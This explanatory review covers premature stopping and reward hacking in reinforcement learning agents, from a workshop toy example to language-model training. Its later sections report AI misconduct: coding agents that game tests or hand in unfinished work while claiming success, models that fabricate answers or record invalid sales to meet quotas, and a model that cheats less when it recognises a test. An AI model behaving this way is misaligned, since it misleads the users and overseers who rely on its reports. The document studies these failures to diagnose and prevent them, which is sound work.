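The choice of potential affects how much harm the missing charge does. If the potential counts every part on the bench, open or finished, the agent also keeps 5 when it finishes the job. Finishing then returns 6 and quitting returns 5, so the agent has a reason to continue. Discounting can reverse this, because an agent that finishes the job stops and collects its reward later. Quitting is the better policy at discount factors below about 0.988.

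Leaving out the charge is an easy mistake because it seems natural to give shaping rewards only for work and none for stopping. Grześ had once proposed something similar, a shaping reward of zero on the last move of an episode. The 2017 paper explains that this doesn't work because the differences in potential can reappear one state earlier. That happens in the workshop, where the five open parts are already on the bench before the agent stops.

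Grześ also gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for moving to the worse ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for moving to the better one, so it should choose the worse ending whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

Without discounting, the final potential could be any number, as long as it was the same for every ending. With discounting, a positive number would be worth more the sooner the agent stopped, so zero is the safe choice. The condition also applies when a time limit ends the episode, if the learning algorithm assigns the interrupted state a value of zero. If the algorithm instead estimates that state's future value, as Gymnasium's "truncated" flag allows, no separate deduction is needed, because a correct estimate already includes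 it.

### When the guarantee is not enough

Reward shaping can make a bad ending look attractive for a while, even when the potential is correctly set to zero at the end of the episode. In *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent in a simulated office has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. The method chooses the potentials automatically, and they are negative until the episode ends, so any ending brings a positive shaping reward. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0, depending on whether the agent has the coffee yet.

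The best policy is still to deliver the coffee, because every policy receives the same total from shaping. A workshop potential equal to minus the number of parts left to finish would have a similar effect. Stopping at an empty bench would immediately earn 5, while an agent that finished everything would earn the same 5 gradually and then the main reward. A fully trained agent would finish the parts, but an agent early in training might stop to collect the immediate 5. The theorem is about the best policy and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

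Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. The method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials nonzero so that shaping affects learning speed more strongly. The paper calls the resulting problem "biased" because its best policy may differ from the original one, but shows that the complete procedure still converges to the original best policy.

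In other systems, the potential is the objective itself. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained an agent to find which connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, are responsible for a particular behaviour. The agent removes connections until it chooses to stop. At each step it earns the change in a potential that is higher when fewer connections remain, with a heavy penalty if those connections no longer reproduce the behaviour closely enough. Stopping earns zero, so the agent keeps whatever potential it has reached.

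Khadka describes this reward as potential-based shaping, but there is no separate main reward for it to preserve. Taking away the agent's final potential when it stops would give every policy almost the same return, leaving the agent hardly anything to learn. Level generators rewarded for reducing the distance to their target work in much the same way. Letting the agent keep its final potential causes premature stopping only if the potential gives credit for unfinished work. Khadka's potential gives little credit to a set of connections that fails to reproduce the behaviour, however small the set is.

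Khadka also ran two tests that did not rely on the reward. Removing the chosen connections from the full model should destroy the behaviour, and a random set of connections of the same size should fail to reproduce it. Both predictions held, or very nearly held, for seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on.

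## How can it be told apart from other reasons for stopping early?

The most informative check is to score a policy that finishes every part, using the same reward the agent trained on. If finishing scores higher than stopping did, the reward does not favour stopping, and the cause is something else. The episode may have ended by rule, the algorithm may have mishandled a time limit, or the agent may have explored too little or learned the wrong goal. Penalties for each step can also make an agent quit, but they usually leave no parts started rather than five unfinished.

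### Episodes that end on a match

*Knot So Simple* (Chen and Artzi, 2025) describes KnotGym, a simulator in which an agent pulls on a rope to tie or untie knots. The goal is a code that records where the rope crosses over and under itself. As soon as the rope's code matches the goal, the agent receives its only positive reward and the episode ends. The agent has no stop action, so it never has to judge whether the knot is done.

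Chen and Artzi also considered requiring the agent to hold the match for several frames, so that it would have to learn when to stop. In preliminary experiments, this seemed to make the tasks even harder, though they give no figures. One likely reason is that the existing rule credits accidental matches. An agent acting at random untangled a knot with two crossings in 11% of episodes, and some of those matches would probably not have lasted.

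In KnotGym, the match is the whole task, so ending there loses nothing. Whether an ending rule does harm in general depends on which states it cuts off. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, studied rules that deliberately end an episode when the agent enters a state that an expert rarely visits. Such rules sped up learning, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, because the agent wasted less time in useless states. The best policy under the rule falls short of the expert's return by at most

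$$H \sum_{s \text{ cut off}} h(s)$$

where $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert visits state $s$ during an episode, $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

A workshop rule that ended the episode whenever two parts were open at once would cause no loss by this measure, because a careful worker never has two parts open. But a rule that ended it when the fifth part was opened would cut off states the worker passes through every time, so the bound would offer no protection.

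### Penalties that make any ending attractive

The sign of the reward for each step can determine whether an agent ends an episode or prolongs it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proved this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence immediately, because zero reward from then on is better than negative reward. If no reward is negative, it avoids such actions.

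*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. A classifier estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more when $D$ is higher. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, and another, $\log D$, is always negative. Since the agent earns nothing after an episode ends, the positive reward encourages it to keep going and the negative one encourages it to end the episode.

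To measure this bias, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5 for every action, so the reward was a positive constant that carried no information about the expert. On a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. The positive reward failed completely on robot-arm tasks that the agent was supposed to finish quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

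A third version, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. They addressed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming it is zero. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

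Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested what happens when an episode can end in more than one way. In one puzzle, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue door, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still shut. With a constant penalty for each step, the agent succeeded every time in an empty room where only the goal ended the episode, but never in the two-door puzzle. Jena and colleagues call this "termination bias".

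In the same puzzle, success was 0.83 with a trained classifier and the negative reward, 0.70 with the paper's own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, and 0.91 with the reward that can take either sign. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the results varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain. The 0.91 result doesn't contradict the earlier warning about that reward, which mainly concerned tasks that reward an agent for staying alive.

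If a step penalty were the cause, the agent in the workshop should stop before opening any parts. Suppose it earns 1 only for stopping with five finished parts, there is no discounting, and every working action carries a penalty of $c$. Finishing returns $1-20c$ and stopping immediately returns 0, so the agent should stop immediately if $c$ is above 0.05. Opening five parts and leaving them unfinished would return $-5c$, which is worse than stopping immediately. If a well-trained agent reliably stops with exactly five open parts, something in the reward is probably giving it credit for them.

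### Time limits that hide later rewards

A time limit can affect an agent's choices even in episodes that it ends itself. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed this on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move reduced the reward by 1, and training episodes lasted at most three steps. When the algorithm treated running out of time as a true ending, the agent always headed for the nearest goal. When the algorithm instead counted the estimated value of the state where time ran out, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal.

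The same mistake could make a workshop agent settle for partial credit. Take the earlier scheme that pays 0.3 for five open parts and 1 for five finished ones, with a discount factor of 0.99. From five open parts, finishing takes 15 more steps and is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, so the agent should continue. Now suppose the designer starts training episodes from random half-finished benches and cuts them off after ten steps. About one step in ten is then a cut-off, and an algorithm that records a value of zero each time will estimate the value of finishing as roughly

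$$(0.99 \times 0.9)^{15} = 0.18$$

which is less than the 0.3 for stopping. The estimate falls below 0.3 once about 7% of the finishing steps are cut-offs. This only leads to quitting if stopping early earns something or continuing has a cost. If the reward is for finished parts alone, even a badly underestimated value for continuing is no worse than the zero for stopping.

With Pardo and colleagues' correction, a one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million. In another version of the task, the limit was a real deadline and the agent could see how much time remained. It learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance. An agent with a real deadline may therefore be right to leave something undone, such as a part it has no time to finish.

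Gymnasium now has separate flags for a cut-off and a true ending, but these are not always enough. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, points out that some algorithms reuse old experience many times. If they store an estimate of the reward that would have followed a cut-off, the estimate becomes outdated as the agent changes. Its solution is to store the interrupted state and recalculate that state's value at each use.

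### Finishing that the agent never discovered

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) produced the same behaviour from two different causes. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where reaching the goal took eight steps and earned 10. Falling into a pit took four steps and also ended the episode. Jueng replaced the pit's usual penalty with a reward and trained ten agents on each version.

When the pit was worth 5, all ten agents ended up in it, even though the goal would have returned 6.38 after discounting and step costs, compared with about 4.0 for the pit. The pit was closer, and falling in ended the episode before the agent could find the goal. All ten agents also ended up in the pit when it was worth 20, but then entering it was the best policy, with a return of 16.86. The pit becomes the better choice at a reward of about 7.8.

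Jueng at first mistook the agents' behaviour in the 5-point version for reward hacking. Computing the best policy showed that those agents had failed to learn, while the agents in the 20-point version had correctly learned a badly specified task. The partial-credit workshop could mislead a designer in the same way. Finishing is the better policy there, but an agent that has never finished a full set may learn to quit, and its bench would then look the same as that of an agent exploiting a target count.

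A stop action makes this kind of failure more likely because it ends exploration. In *Learning to recover*, Abdellaoui, Benabbou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search for new schedules when something disrupts the transport of logs by truck. A search that finds nothing useful incurs a penalty of at least 0.3, and a useful one usually earns 1 or more. They warn that the agent could come to choose "stop" every time, because stopping carries no penalty and searching does. They therefore reward it for varying its choice of actions, and penalize it by 0.5 for stopping while a promising range remains unsearched. They present the danger as a reason for this design, not as an experimental result.

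Random exploration can also end an episode directly. Suppose a workshop agent has learned to finish everything but, during training, picks one of its three actions at random on 30% of steps. It then has a 10% chance of stopping by accident at each step and would complete all 20 working actions in only about 12% of episodes. In training episodes alone, the agent would usually appear to quit early. Turning off the random actions would show that it had learned to finish.

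### A goal learned wrongly from a correct reward

An agent can also stop early because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish this from specification gaming in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The agent performs well in training, then competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this can happen when a feature of the environment predicts the reward during training but not afterwards.

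Suppose a workshop agent is rewarded only for finished parts, but during training a machine finishes every part the agent opens. Five parts on the bench always means five finished parts, so the agent could learn to stop when it sees five. If the designer later removes the machine and expects the agent to finish the parts itself, the agent may open five parts and stop.

The training reward can distinguish an agent that learned the wrong goal from one that exploits a target count. An agent that learned the wrong goal delivered finished parts during training but would score zero on the same reward in the new workshop. One that exploits a count would leave parts unfinished in both workshops and still score high. The designer therefore needs to keep calculating the training reward after training ends, even if the agent no longer learns from it.

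### A procedure for finding the cause

The following tests start with the one that takes the least effort to run. No published experiment has run them as a set on an agent with a target count, so the predictions come from reasoning about the mechanism. The numbers apply to the five-part example without breakages, and the step-cost test also assumes no discounting.

| Test | Result that points to the count reward | Result that points elsewhere |
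|---|---|---|
| Log open parts, finished parts, episode length and the last action | The agent opens five parts and then selects "stop" | No stop action: an ending rule or time limit. Empty bench: a step penalty, or an agent that has learned nothing |
| Score a scripted policy that finishes everything | It earns no more than the agent | It earns more: too little exploration, a mishandled time limit or a wrongly learned goal |
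| Vary the cost of each working action | Five open parts below 0.2, an empty bench above | Five finished parts below 0.05, an empty bench above: a step penalty |
| Raise the discount factor | Finishing never becomes the better policy | The agent starts finishing: it had been taking partial credit to avoid a delay |
| Replace "stop" with "wait" and charge a little for work | The agent waits beside five open parts | The agent finishes them: the stop action had been cutting exploration short |
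| Reward finished parts only | The agent finishes them | The agent still stops early: another cause remains |

The log should count open and finished parts separately, because a single total of five would not show whether the parts were finished. It should also record whether the algorithm chose each action at random. Jueng's teaching tool records this for every step, along with the action the agent would otherwise have taken. Episode length also helps, because an agent that has mastered the target count takes exactly six actions, five to open parts and one to stop. If the number of parts varies widely between episodes, the agent has probably not learned the target.

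The scripted policy needs no training, but the designer must score it on the complete reward, including discounting, step costs and shaping. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns less than quitting does under the original count reward, but more than quitting does under partial credit. The designer should record the shaping reward separately from the main one, in case the agent is keeping a shaping reward for open parts when it stops. An inefficient script could also make finishing look worse than it is, so if the script scores poorly, the designer should try a more efficient one.

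The remaining tests involve training new agents, preferably several for each setting, because a single run may succeed or fail by luck. Changing the step penalty can affect what an agent discovers as well as what it prefers. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about agents that start with every estimate at zero. When only the goal earns a reward, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states, while a penalty for each step keeps the growth polynomial. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) also found that a step penalty removed the exploration problem in a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley. Those agents could not quit, however. If an agent has a stop action, a penalty may teach it to quit before it discovers anything. Calculating the scripted policy's return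 at each step penalty shows what the reward favours, regardless of what an agent discovers.

The discount factor has a similar double effect. Under partial credit, quitting is the best policy whenever the discount factor is below about 0.92, so raising it to 0.99 should make a well-trained agent finish. Under the count reward, raising it to 1 only makes quitting and finishing equally good, so the reward could still be the cause of early stopping even if an agent finishes after that change. A very low discount factor can also prevent learning altogether. In Jueng's grid with its normal rewards, agents reached the best return with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95 but never solved the task with a factor of 0.

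Researchers already remove stop actions for related reasons. Jena and colleagues disabled the "done" action in their puzzles so that only events in the environment could end an episode. The documentation for the software library imitation recommends testing imitation methods on episodes of fixed length, because the way an episode ends can reveal the task. In two standard tasks, an algorithm can succeed by learning only whether the reward should be positive or negative.

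Deleting only the workshop's stop action would give a misleading result. The agent could then only open parts or work on them. With five parts on the bench, opening another would spoil the count, so even an agent on the count reward would work on the parts it had. The designer should therefore add a "wait" action, allow at least 20 steps, and give the reward when time runs out. Finishing the parts then no longer delays the reward, so the test needs a small penalty for work to break the tie between finishing and waiting. With a penalty of 0.01 for each working action and none for waiting, opening five parts and waiting returns 0.95 under the count reward, and finishing them returns 0.80. If only finished parts count, opening five and waiting returns −0.05, and finishing still returns 0.80.

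The most direct test is to reward only finished parts, but if the agent still stops early, the result is hard to interpret. An untrained agent almost never finishes five parts by chance, so it may not have found the new reward. The designer can make the reward easy to find by starting some episodes with four finished parts and a fifth that needs one more step, then gradually moving the starting point back to an empty bench. If the agent learns to finish from an empty bench, the old count reward was probably the cause. If it finishes only from the easy starting points, exploration is still a problem, and the count reward may also have contributed.

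## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning stop early for similar reasons?

Some language models do stop early for similar reasons. In one training experiment, a model scored on individual reasoning steps learned to think about a problem and stop before solving it, for much the same reason that the workshop agent leaves its parts unfinished. Rewards for subtasks and tests have more often led to padding and cheating. Fully trained coding agents also stop too soon, but the evidence doesn't tie this to any particular reward.

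A language model generates its answer piece by piece and ends it with a special marker, so producing that marker is a stop action. An agent built on a language model also chooses when to stop using tools and submit its work.

### Visible checks and a hidden keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes writing tasks that include a target count. One prompt asked a small language model for a short response about the benefits of exercise and set nine rules. The response had to be exactly five sentences long, for example, with 8 to 15 words in each sentence and no commas. A program checked the rules and also gave a hidden reward for the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The full reward was

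$$R = (1-h)\,V + h\,S$$

where $V$ is the visible score, $S$ is 1 if the response contains "silver" and 0 if it doesn't, and $h$ is the weight on the hidden reward. In the standard version, $V$ is the share of the nine rules that the response satisfies, so writing exactly five sentences earns $(1-h)/9$. Prime Intellect gives no value for $h$, which makes it hard to judge how strong a hidden reward has to be.

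None of the nine rules requires the sentences to make sense. Five lines of correctly formatted nonsense would earn the full visible score, just as five untouched blanks do in the workshop. Prime Intellect tracked the hidden word but not the quality of the writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model wrote such nonsense.

An experiment by Prime Intellect shows when a side reward takes over. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps under several versions of the visible score.

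| What earned the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all nine rules at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest rule | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Share of all nine rules passed | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Share of seven rules passed | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

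The keyword spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already at its maximum. According to Prime Intellect, this is because when all the responses being compared have the same visible score, only the keyword separates them. The table gives one figure for each version and no measure of variation between runs, so a difference as small as that between 47 and 51 may be due to chance.

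This suggests why a small discount could have such a large effect in the workshop. Once an agent reliably has five parts on the bench when it stops, the count is the same in every episode and no longer provides a training signal. Rewards then differ only by the few hundredths that the agent gains by stopping sooner, and training can act on that difference. The comparison is loose because "silver" had nothing to do with the writing task, while stopping sooner is a by-product of how the workshop agent does its job.

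Reinforcement learning can make a shortcut common even if it was rare before training. In a separate test with stories about an ancient forest, only 0.16% of the untrained model's stories contained the word "Tuesday". After 100 steps of training with a reward for the word, 47.7% did. The workshop shortcut starts out about ten times as common as "Tuesday" did, since an agent acting at random opens exactly five parts and stops in about 1.6% of episodes.

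Two attempts to restrict the model backfired. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the keyword spread more readily because the visible score had become harder to raise. Telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeoff from step 64 to step 41.

### Scores for each step of a solution

The closest match to premature stopping comes from work on mathematics problems. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. The standard method adds up the scores of the remaining steps, as in the return defined at the start.

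Summing the scores can reward a model for stopping before it solves the problem. In an invented example, a response begins with three steps of planning, which score 0.5 each, and continues with six steps of calculation, which average −0.2 because some contain mistakes. The whole response earns 0.3, while the planning alone earns 1.5. Cheng and colleagues show a real response that also has three planning steps and six calculation steps, in which the summed scores made the planning more likely and the incorrect calculations less likely. They call the resulting behaviour "only thinking, not solving".

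The workshop's stopping rule explains this. Stopping brings no further reward, which is better than the negative total expected from the remaining steps. These scores reward the early steps and penalise the later ones, so the model starts the work and leaves it unfinished, even without a target count. If every step were penalised, the model would not start at all.

Training with summed scores collapsed by step 25. At step 80, the models averaged about 30 on five sets of competition problems, down from 39.5 before training. These scores measure the overall damage but don't show how often a response ended before the solution began.

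Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the steps. The worst step then determines the value of the whole response, and adding easy steps earns nothing extra. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the average rose to 49.3.

The lowest score still gives the model no reason to continue, though, because adding a step to a response can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. At best, continuing earns the same as stopping, as in the undiscounted workshop. When Cheng and colleagues relied on step scores alone, the model eventually exploited them, at training step 270, by producing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. They attribute this to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and so gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows it. Adding a reward for correct final answers on about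 a tenth of the problems kept the training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

A different fault produced solutions with only one step. To judge whether a response is better than usual, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from its score, and one version subtracted it once for every step. With a baseline of 0.2, a two-step response with a total score of 1 comes out at 0.6, while a ten-step response with the same score comes out at −1. The model therefore learned to write everything as a single, extremely long step. The low step count alone could be mistaken for early stopping, but the model was writing too much.

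### Subagents started and subagents finished

In the workshop, the reward fails to distinguish between starting a part and finishing it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced the same distinction when it trained Kimi K2.5, a language model that can divide a task among copies of a model working in parallel. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls the copies "subagents" and the model that directs them the "orchestrator". Training changes only the orchestrator, whose reward has three terms:

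$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting subagents, the second rewards the share of them that finish their subtasks, and the third rewards the result of the whole task. Moonshot included the first because the orchestrator otherwise tended to settle into doing everything with a single agent. But a reward for starting subagents encourages the orchestrator to start many of them without dividing the task usefully. The report calls this "spurious parallelism", a form of reward hacking that the second term is meant to prevent.

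This is the clearest parallel among current models to a count that treats open parts as finished. But this count is open-ended, so, as one would expect, the orchestrator keeps starting subagents instead of stopping at a set number. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the same behaviour, as "pseudo-parallelism", among five recurring failures in such systems. In its account of the reward, Moonshot doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or how much the second term reduced it.

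An orchestrator could also satisfy the second term by giving ten subagents ten trivial tasks and getting a perfect finish rate. The third term rules this out, and by the end of training it is the only one left, because Moonshot gradually reduces the other two to zero.

Moonshot also limits how long a task may take, and its way of measuring length removes most of the benefit of padding. It counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 4, 6 and 9 steps, the stage counts as 10 steps, not 20. Adding a fourth subagent that does nothing useful wouldn't change the count, so this measure gives no reason to add idle subagents but doesn't penalise them.

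Moonshot's report also describes a problem closer to premature stopping, in which models trained under a strict limit on reasoning length often cut their reasoning short later, even when they had room for more. Such a limit resembles the workshop's charge for each action, since both discourage further work whether or not it is needed. Moonshot addressed the problem by switching the limit on and off during training and applying it only to problems the model already solved often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, responses became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of what the model cut was repeated checking and mechanical calculation, so some of the stopping that a length limit encourages is an improvement.

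### Bonuses that kept an agent from stopping

A small student project on code repair found the opposite of premature stopping. A controller with about 7,000 parameters chose among eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests and stopping, while a language model wrote the code. The project did not train the language model, so the result is evidence more about rewards for intermediate events than about language models.

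One version of the reward gave the controller 1 for stopping with all its tests passing, minus a penalty for the computation it used. Another dropped the penalty and added bonuses along the way, including 0.05 for a valid new test and 0.10 if the test caught an existing bug. With the bonuses, stop actions fell from 19% of all actions to 4%, and the average episode grew from 5.2 steps to 14.5, out of a maximum of 20. All five controllers trained this way solved none of the 29 problems held back for testing.

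Part of that contrast comes from the charge, which encourages early stopping. But compared with a third version that had neither the charge nor the bonuses, the version with bonuses still had fewer stop actions (4% rather than 15%) and longer episodes (14.5 steps rather than 6.4), so the bonuses explain most of the change.

A controller could earn bonuses only while the episode continued. In principle, one that spent half of its 20 steps writing tests that each caught the bug could collect 1.5, more than it would get for finishing. To keep collecting, it would have to leave the bug in place. Four of the five controllers had solved 80% to 90% of the test problems early in training, before they learned to pursue the bonuses. Their true return rose and then fell, as Karwowski and colleagues describe.

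Cheng and colleagues' models and this controller both earned rewards for intermediate steps, but the models stopped too soon and the controller hardly stopped at all. They behaved differently because the rewards still to come differed in sign. Continuing was likely to earn the controller more bonuses, while the models' attempts at a solution were likely to score low.

### Does reasoning training lead to more gaming?

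The evidence so far concerns what a particular reward did during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead tested finished models for specification gaming in eight settings. To see the effect of training, they compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rise from 10% to 13.2% counts as 32%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other models. Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest the rise may have been larger in coding settings because much of the training used coding tasks.

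Two of the settings involve a count. In one, the model works through a set of tasks and learns that a program will check only that each task has an answer in the right format. One of the task files is empty. A model games this check by making up an answer, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did when it invented a summary of an article that wasn't there. In the other, a model working in sales is short of its quarterly quota, and the valid sales left to record aren't enough to reach it. A model games the quota by recording an invalid sale.

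Neither setting measures premature stopping. In both, the honest choice is to stop with the count incomplete, and the model games the task by completing it anyway. Another setting gives the model a programming problem with one incorrect test and lets it withdraw without submitting any code. Giving models this option substantially reduced the gaming but didn't end it.

It's hard to attribute the increases to a change in the models' inclinations. Before the extra training, some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability. The study also doesn't examine the rewards used in training, so we can't tell from it whether any of them counted steps or subtasks. The models it covers, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer the newest.

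### Coding agents that hand in unfinished work

People who use coding agents report premature stopping. Fu's essay *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guess which tests an evaluation will run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as those pass. Fu calls this premature stopping "early stopping" and cites Anthropic's term for the pattern, "agentic laziness", from the documentation of Claude Haiku 4.5.

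Fu proposes that the model guesses what its grader will check and treats passing that check as the end of the job. The essay has no data of its own on stopping, so this is a hypothesis from someone who has trained such agents. Fu cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model came to rely more on its beliefs about the grader during training. That supports the first half of the explanation but doesn't show that the model stopped sooner as a result.

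One of Fu's examples, from DeepMind, closely resembles GenProg's repair of the sorting program, except that the agent exploited a gap in its own test rather than in tests people had written. The agent had to write a test before writing the code. It learned to test only that an empty list produced an empty list, and then wrote code that always returned an empty list.

Fu doesn't consider the behaviour reward hacking, because the agent tampers with nothing and exploits no loophole. Krakovna and colleagues' broader definition doesn't require tampering, so under it the behaviour is specification gaming if the tests specify the task. If the agent has guessed wrong about the tests, it has simply misjudged when the work was done.

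*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that of 300 requests that coding agents got wrong, at least 43 (14%) involved a test that the agent had run, that was still failing when it last appeared in the agent's output, and that the grader also found failing. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results. Fu's account doesn't fit these cases well. An agent that quits when an easy test passes has at least some sign of success, but these agents had seen a relevant test fail and handed in the work anyway. The count doesn't show whether, for instance, they dismissed the failure as unrelated to the request or gave up on fixing it.

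Agents can also leave work incomplete when they can't see a score. *Building to the Test* (2026) had a coding agent write a software library, sometimes with access to the tests and sometimes without. When the agent couldn't see the tests, it built less of the library than requested. When it could, it passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. The second result looks like specification gaming. The first could come from habits learned in training, a misunderstanding of the request, or limited ability, and the comparison can't show which.

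User complaints suggest that doing too much may be a more visible problem than doing too little. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into categories, labeling 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and 6.0% "reward hacking". The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did half a job. None of the categories is for stopping early, so any such reports would be filed under other categories.

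### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the most recent broad comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

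These rates measure cheating, not premature stopping. Faisal counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. An agent that quit halfway and admitted it would do none of these things, so a model with a very low cheating rate could still leave a lot of work unfinished.

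The rates may also depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will behave as well in use as it does in a test.

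How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A single cheating rate for each model would therefore miss large differences between conditions. No comparable rates exist for premature stopping.

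### When stopping is the right choice

An agent that is on course to fail should stop early, because each further step costs money and produces nothing. This is the workshop's rule for stopping, applied to the true objective instead of a proxy. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle in a monitor, a small language model separate from the coding agent. The monitor was trained on thousands of completed runs, labelled by whether they eventually passed their tests. From the fifth step on, it reads the agent's latest three actions and their results at every third step, and ends the run if the predicted chance of failure is high enough.

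The monitor saved more on harder tasks. On software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, it kept 99% of the GPT-5.6 Luna runs that would have succeeded, ended only 5% of those that would have failed, and reduced the cost of each solved task by 4.5%. It stopped none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on the same tasks, so it saved nothing. On harder and more expensive tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it reduced the cost of each solved task by 24.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

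The cost per solved task is also a proxy, and a policy can lower it by abandoning work that would have succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the harder tasks, the monitor lost 40 of the 144 tasks that the agent would have solved, keeping 72.2% of the successful runs. The reported percentages imply that total spending fell by about 45%, and that completing every run would have recovered those 40 solutions at roughly 1.6 times the usual cost of a solved task. Stopping was the right policy only for users to whom a solution was worth less than that, which excludes anyone who needed the bugs fixed.

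The monitor also differs from the workshop agent in what it gains by stopping. It learned from the final outcome of each run, and a run that it ends counts as unsolved. The workshop agent receives the full reward for a bench of untouched blanks, so we can't tell from its stopping whether more work would have been worthwhile.

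## Which changes to the reward prevent it, and what do they cost?

Rewarding only finished parts is the most direct fix, and in the five-part example it makes finishing the best policy. But it requires a reliable test of whether a part is finished, and an untrained agent may almost never earn the reward. The other fixes reduce one of these problems or try to work with an imperfect reward. No published experiment has tested any of these fixes on an agent that stopped because its count matched a target, so the workshop figures here are calculations, and the experiments concern other failures.

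### Counting only finished parts

Giving the agent 0.2 for each finished part, up to five, makes the reward much easier to find than giving it 1 only for a full set. An agent acting at random opens a part before stopping in half of its episodes, and in one in eight of those it goes on to take three working steps. If it always works on its oldest unfinished part, it therefore finishes at least one part in about 6% of episodes.

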